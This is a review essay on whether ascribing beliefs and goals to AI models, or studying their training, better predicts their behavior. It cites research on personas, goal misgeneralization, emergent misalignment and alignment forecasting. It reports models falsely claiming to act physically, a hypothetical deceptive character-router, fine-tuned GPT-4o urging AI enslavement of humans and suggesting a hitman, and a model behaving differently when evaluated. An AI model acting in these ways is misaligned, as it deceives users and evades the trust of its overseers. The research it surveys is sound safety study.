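Other evidence comes from behavior that developers probably did not reward. OpenAI's model o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Such claims make sense if the network builds the Assistant partly out of human characters. But they could also come from a network that merely repeats what people tend to write, so they are weak evidence for a coherent character.

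Studies of networks' internal activity provide stronger support. Researchers have found patterns of activity that occur when a network processes text by sycophantic or sarcastic people. When they strengthen one of these patterns, the Assistant becomes sycophantic or sarcastic too. Marks and colleagues caution that patterns surviving from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make them overrepresented in researchers' findings.

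Models make some mistakes that don't look like those of any character. They have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that the equation was correct, began its answer by saying it was wrong, and then apologized and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues reply that an author who is wrong about the boiling point of water can't write a character who is right about it. This is a reasonable defense, but it limits what the theory can predict. We can predict from the character what the Assistant will try to do, but we need to know about the network and its training to judge whether it will succeed.

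The persona selection model is itself a theory about design, because it describes what each phase of training produces. In the model, that description justifies predicting the Assistant's behavior from its beliefs and goals. Millikan argued that we may expect a pattern of rational behavior to continue only if something in the system's history explains it. For the Assistant, the explanation is that training built a simulator of characters and then selected one of them.

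The same history indicates where such predictions should fail. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the prompt "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, and the model continued it with technical data from a programming file. Someone who knew that Claude is helpful would have expected a poem, but they would have been less confident if they also knew that post-training had consisted almost entirely of dialogues.

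### Whether the character is the whole story

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behavior the Assistant's character explains. On the shoggoth view, named after a tentacled monster, the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and only the characters in the simulation have goals. An intermediate possibility is that post-training adds a simple router, a mechanism that chooses which character to present.

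If a network has a router that selects which character it portrays, it could mislead users without any character lying. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to portray an Alice who lies, or its router might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth when he said he didn't know, so a forecaster who had correctly judged both characters to be honest would still fail to foresee the deception.

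One experiment shows the Assistant's preferences affecting how a model completes a user's message. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between calculating a probability with dice (heads) and writing a program to poison a city's water supply (tails). The message stopped just before the result, and Sonnet continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

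This counts against the idea that a finished chatbot merely predicts text as its base model did. It doesn't show whether the network has preferences of its own or whether the Assistant's traits have spread to other text, and Marks and colleagues accept that several of the views can explain it. They also expect that much more post-training could give networks goals that belong to no character. Marks and colleagues did not find that the theory became a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they describe this as an intuition and did not measure it.

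### Why a model's beliefs are hard to identify

Even if beliefs and goals predict behavior well, a forecaster still has to find out what they are. Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, point out that if we know two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often infer the third. We can usually assume that animals want food, safety or a mate, so their actions reveal what they believe. We are unsure what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and in an ordinary conversation its only actions are its statements. If a man says the ice is safe but refuses to step on it, his refusal reveals what he believes, but when a chatbot contradicts itself, we have no other action to show which statement, if either, it believes.

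The prompt can also change what a model seems to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival Chinese model. It was very hard to get Gemini to drop this identity under ordinary questioning, and the researchers concluded that the instructions had probably changed its belief about what it was. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

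In a test of honesty, the instructions cast Gemini as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents after a security incident. It assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its posture and steady voice as a novelist might, which suggests that it treated the task as fiction. When Smith and colleagues told models in such tests to stop role-playing, the models almost always went back to their real identity. Assigning a model a role seems to change a belief in some cases and start a performance in others, and a forecaster can't tell which has happened from a single answer.

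Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. Besides the idea of a separate agent for each session, they suggest that a model might have a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, that leads it to say things it doesn't believe. This would explain the instability, but almost any answer could please somebody. Unless the goal helps us predict which answer the model will give, ascribing it to the model is no more useful than ascribing desires to a lectern, as Dennett's imagined theorist does.

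Games provide better evidence of planning. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments by Mei and colleagues with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. After playing the proposer, GPT-4 tended to ask for a smaller share in the other role. Coding agents provide further evidence because they pursue an objective over many steps.

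Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence from games suggestive but not decisive, because users set the agents' objectives, the agents they consider start each session without memories, and the agents' apparent goals may be a patchwork of tendencies from different stages of training. A forecaster can still use a goal that a user has set to predict what an agent will do. A patchwork would be a bigger problem for prediction, because if two tendencies conflict and neither reliably overrides the other, knowing both is not enough to predict the outcome.

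### Predicting well and having a mind

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish the claim that ascribing beliefs to a chatbot predicts its behavior from the claim that the chatbot has a mind. They describe the intentional stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about a system's real nature, and they hold that the claim that a machine has real intentions needs separate support.

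Dennett went further, writing in a passage Frankish quotes that any system whose behavior the strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Frankish calls such theories shallow, because they identify beliefs with patterns in what a system does. Deep theories require internal states that represent the world and play the right part in reasoning. Frankish adopts a shallow theory partly to give language models the benefit of the doubt. Someone who holds a deep theory can accept every successful prediction about Balzac and still deny that ChatGPT believes anything. Even on Dennett's theory, having beliefs doesn't make a system conscious or a person.

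Dennett was alarmed by how easily people overlook this last point. In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, he warned against "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass for human beings. He wrote that our inclination to treat anything that talks sensibly as a person is "almost impossible to resist, even for experts". He worried that whoever controls such systems could manipulate people by exploiting their fears and anxieties, and he wanted laws against making or passing on counterfeit people.

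Some readers thought this contradicted his philosophy. In the comments on *Dennett on AI*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, one asked how Dennett could object if people found it useful to treat the systems as real. Another replied that he was worried about counterfeit people and had said nothing about counterfeit intentional systems. *Counterfeit digital persons* (Schliesser, 2023) draws the same distinction. Every person is an intentional system, but being a person is a moral or legal status, and a system doesn't acquire it just because we can predict its behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Schliesser adds that companies can design products so that we automatically treat them as persons.

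A post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute mentions a study in which 67% of participants attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. If fluent conversation is enough to produce such judgments, then finding it natural to ascribe beliefs and desires to a chatbot is no evidence that those ascriptions will predict what it does. Frankish worries that users will mistake the chat game for real cooperation and trust the answers too much. Such a user might expect the model to admit when it is unsure, as a helpful friend would, and so accept a wrong answer about where Balzac married.

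## Where the two views part and what the experiments show

Someone who treats a chatbot as a cooperative friend and someone who studies its training will often expect the same answer. When they do, a correct prediction favors neither method, so the informative cases are those where their predictions differ. Some of the clearest involve small game-playing programs, whose training researchers control completely, and language models that researchers deliberately trained on bad examples.

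### Whether a system comes to want its reward

In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm then makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a program trained this way does not necessarily want reward. Suppose an engineer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. It doesn't strengthen a desire for the button to be pressed, because no such desire contributed to the action. If the robot later learned what the button does, it would have no particular reason to seize it.

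Turner argues that selecting programs that get a lot of reward need not produce programs that seek it, because this selection also favors seeking anything that reliably accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training favors seeking red things as strongly as seeking reward. Evolution likewise selected for reproductive success without making it people's main goal.

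*Making the “stance” explicit* puts the point in Dennett's terms. Training that favored high reward is a fact about a program's design, but it doesn't imply that the program has reward as its goal, or any goal at all.

Turner's argument covers one family of learning methods, and he accepts that others, under ideal conditions, are mathematically guaranteed to find the behavior that earns the most reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of methods. Turner also noted that he had not analyzed language models. Unlike the robot, they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they might already have thoughts about reward that it could strengthen.

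*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows that a program can learn a goal other than the one its developers rewarded. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles skillfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

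Before the coin moved, an observer taking the intentional stance would have seen an agent that reliably reached coins, and would probably have concluded that it wanted them. Someone who knew only the reward would have agreed. A forecaster who also examined the training levels would have noticed that running right earned just as much reward, giving them reason to doubt that the agent would go for the coin once it moved. But they could not have told from the levels alone which goal the agent had learned.

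Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that come up more often. In another of their games, agents earned reward by opening chests with keys. After training in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, they went out of their way to collect keys they didn't need. These two criteria don't always predict which substitute an agent will learn. The researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in the training favored color over shape.

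After the CoinRun agent failed, the intentional stance became useful again if one attributed a different goal to the agent. To find out whether it wanted to go right or to reach the wall at the end, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. One can therefore predict the agent's movements by assuming it wants to go right, but that assumption doesn't describe everything the network learned.

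The result has held up in replications. In *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, barely more than a baseline agent's 55.50%, and it didn't seek the coin out. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. The reward was the same in every version, so a forecaster needs to know the training data as well as the objective.

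### Whether narrow training has narrow effects

Emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad behavior causes others, is a harder test because the effects reach far beyond the training examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an experiment they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every response contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. It said that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband.

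In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for code with security flaws, for purposes such as teaching. This training did not cause similar misbehavior. They concluded that the assistant's apparent intent during training matters, not just the content of its responses.

The persona account predicts the model's behavior better than the assumption that a model learns only what it practices, which would have led a forecaster to expect only insecure code. A forecaster using the persona account asks what sort of person would write the replies the model was trained on. Slipping flaws into a stranger's program suggests malice, but a person who supplies them to a teacher who wants examples may just be following instructions. Marks and colleagues explain both results this way. They apply the same reasoning to a model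 that was trained to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as someone in the nineteenth century might.

But Marks and colleagues published their account a year after the finding. They trace versions of the idea to 2022, so somebody could have used it to forecast the result, but Betley and colleagues report that the result surprised even researchers in the field. A forecaster using the account also has some freedom in choosing the character. An incompetent programmer writes insecure code too, and a forecaster who chose that character would predict careless answers, not praise for Nazi ideology. Unless someone specifies in advance which character the data suggest, the account can only explain the result afterward.

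We also can't use it to predict which models will be affected. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. In their experiments it appeared late, after the model had nearly mastered the coding task, so stopping the training earlier could often prevent it. But Betley and colleagues had found that, in a Qwen model, learning the task and becoming misaligned were too closely intertwined for early stopping to be a simple remedy. Some of the disagreement may come from measurement. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned, and the choice of questions.

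Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the training data predict which prompts will draw harmful answers. Before fine-tuning a model, they averaged its internal activity on the training prompts and measured how far its activity on each of 822 other prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, prompts that had been closer to the average tended to draw more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The models showed almost no such relationship before fine-tuning.

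This is a forecast from design in a fairly strict sense, because it uses only the training data and the model before it was trained on that data. It is less precise than the correlation suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer of each network that gave the best result. The distances show which prompts are most at risk if misalignment occurs, but not whether it will occur.

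Li and colleagues also rewrote training examples without changing their content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code. Switching between code and advice or chat formats reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. In another experiment, they simply instructed models to be evil. The resulting answers were harmful too, but on average their harmfulness had almost no relationship to distance from the training data (−0.08, against −0.75 for the fine-tuned models). The researchers take both results as evidence against the view that the model acquires a general evil persona.

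Olmo, one of the four models, was an exception to the averages, with a correlation about as strong after the evil instruction (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65). Marks and colleagues also need not claim that the new character is equally wicked everywhere, since people behave worse in some settings than in others. The experiments count against a character that is evil in every situation, but a forecaster could still use a persona whose bad behavior depends on the situation.

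A fuller account of training might combine the two ideas. Chen, Lee and colleagues tested something close to this in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026). Their benchmark has more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given fault, such as sycophancy or deception. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 faults. The test used the five most capable models and datasets that the forecasting system had not seen, so the system could not succeed by remembering outcomes.

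Leading language models forecast poorly when they were only shown the data and asked for a forecast. Chen and colleagues scored them by how often they ranked a case where the fault appeared above a case where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 on this measure, and the leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to forecast their own behavior scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing.

The researchers' system scored 0.801. One language model looks through the dataset for harmful patterns, and another rates how coherently those patterns push toward each fault. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with how often the fault appeared in earlier experiments and how prone the model already was to it. The formula depends almost entirely on one number, which measures the dataset's strongest push toward any fault. Chen and colleagues included this number because earlier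 work had traced emergent misalignment to a broad misaligned persona rather than the topic of the training data.

So the persona idea can help predict new cases when a forecaster applies it to the training data. This doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the first case, because the system was built on what researchers learned from that case. The system's success is also limited to answers on multiple-choice questions. When the researchers used its signals to remove suspect training examples, the models usually improved on those questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

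### Whether the specification predicts conduct

Most users know nothing about a model's training data, but they can read what its developers want it to do. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which it also uses in training. The document keeps some firm rules but mostly explains the reasons for the conduct Anthropic wants and describes the character Anthropic hopes Claude will have.

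A specification of this kind combines the two methods of prediction. The reader starts from the designer's intentions, as in the intentional designer stance of Vermaas and colleagues, and learns which values the designer wanted the model to have. The reader can then predict what someone with those values would do in a case that no rule covers. A list of rules helps much less in such cases. But the prediction depends on whether training produced the character described in the document.

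Training on a description can sometimes make it true, as the Pangolin experiment showed. Marks and colleagues cite another example from 2025, in which Hua and colleagues trained Llama Nemotron on documents that described it as adding type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) only when it is being evaluated. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. In both cases, the model learned a single, easily checked habit, but following a constitution requires good judgment about conflicting aims.

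Models also do things that their developers are unlikely to have wanted. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, including words about hiding a secret goal. The model continued the text with a goal of making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. Someone who knew what people have written about AI would have been more likely to guess it than someone who had read only the specification.

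A model that follows its specification when released may stop doing so after someone else trains it further, as GPT-4o did in the insecure-code experiment. Betley and colleagues found that the insecure-code models typically still refused explicitly harmful requests but volunteered harmful advice in response to innocent ones. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests showed the opposite pattern. A forecaster who sees a model follow one part of its specification therefore can't infer that it will follow the rest. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* similarly reports that a low overall rate of misalignment can hide large changes in particular behaviors.

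### Comparing the stances directly

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned part of Dennett's scheme into a calculation. They treat a system as a *device* if they describe it by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and as an *agent* if they describe it by a goal that it pursues. They then ask which kind of description makes the observed behavior more probable. If both are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

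*P*(agent | behavior) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

Here *A* is the probability of the behavior if the system is an agent, averaged over the goals it might have, and *D* is its probability if the system is a device, averaged over the rules it might follow.

In the paper's example, a triangle moves around a grid containing walls and four colored balloons. A device chooses each move based on its previous move and whatever is directly in front of it. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and usually, but not always, takes a shortest route. In one trial, the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. *A* was about 0.000012 and *D* about 0.000000013, so the probability that it was an agent was about 99.9%. Both numbers are tiny because any exact sequence of moves is improbable, but only their ratio matters. When the triangle ran in circles or turned at every wall, the device description was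 much more probable.

Something can be inefficient and still count as an agent. The triangle once took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, and the calculation still favored the agent description, because a simple rule would rarely have led it there.

Langosco and colleagues used this method to define goal misgeneralization, in which an agent earns little reward in a new environment but its behavior there still fits the agent description better. In a small maze, the probability of being an agent was above 99.9% for a program that went to the goal's old location, and about 7% for one that had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments and that choosing a sensible list of possible goals is hard.

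The comparison also leaves out the design stance, which matters most here. Orseau and colleagues present devices as the counterpart of the physical stance and acknowledge the omission in a footnote. Their method therefore can't show whether a forecaster would do better with a system's training record or with its apparent goals. None of the other experiments described here gave one forecaster the training record, another the specification and a third a list of ascribed goals, and then scored them on the same new cases. Li and colleagues came closest, but they compared two ways of making a model misbehave rather than two people's forecasts.

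In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any such calculation can measure an objective property of a system. If a mouse heads for some cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its path fits all three. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good a way to pursue it as any other. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the model an observer has chosen for it.

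In one of Orseau and colleagues' trials, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned away and went to the green one. For these same moves, the device description was far better if an agent could have only one goal throughout, but the agent description was far better when the researchers allowed agents to change their goals.

Dennett would probably not have been troubled by this, since he thought the choice of stance depends on the observer's purpose. A forecaster can leave many of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions open, because the difference between two descriptions of a goal matters for prediction only when they lead to different expectations. For the CoinRun agent, "reach the coin", "reach the wall" and "go right" led to the same predictions throughout training. Moving the coin ruled out the first, and making the wall permeable ruled out the second.
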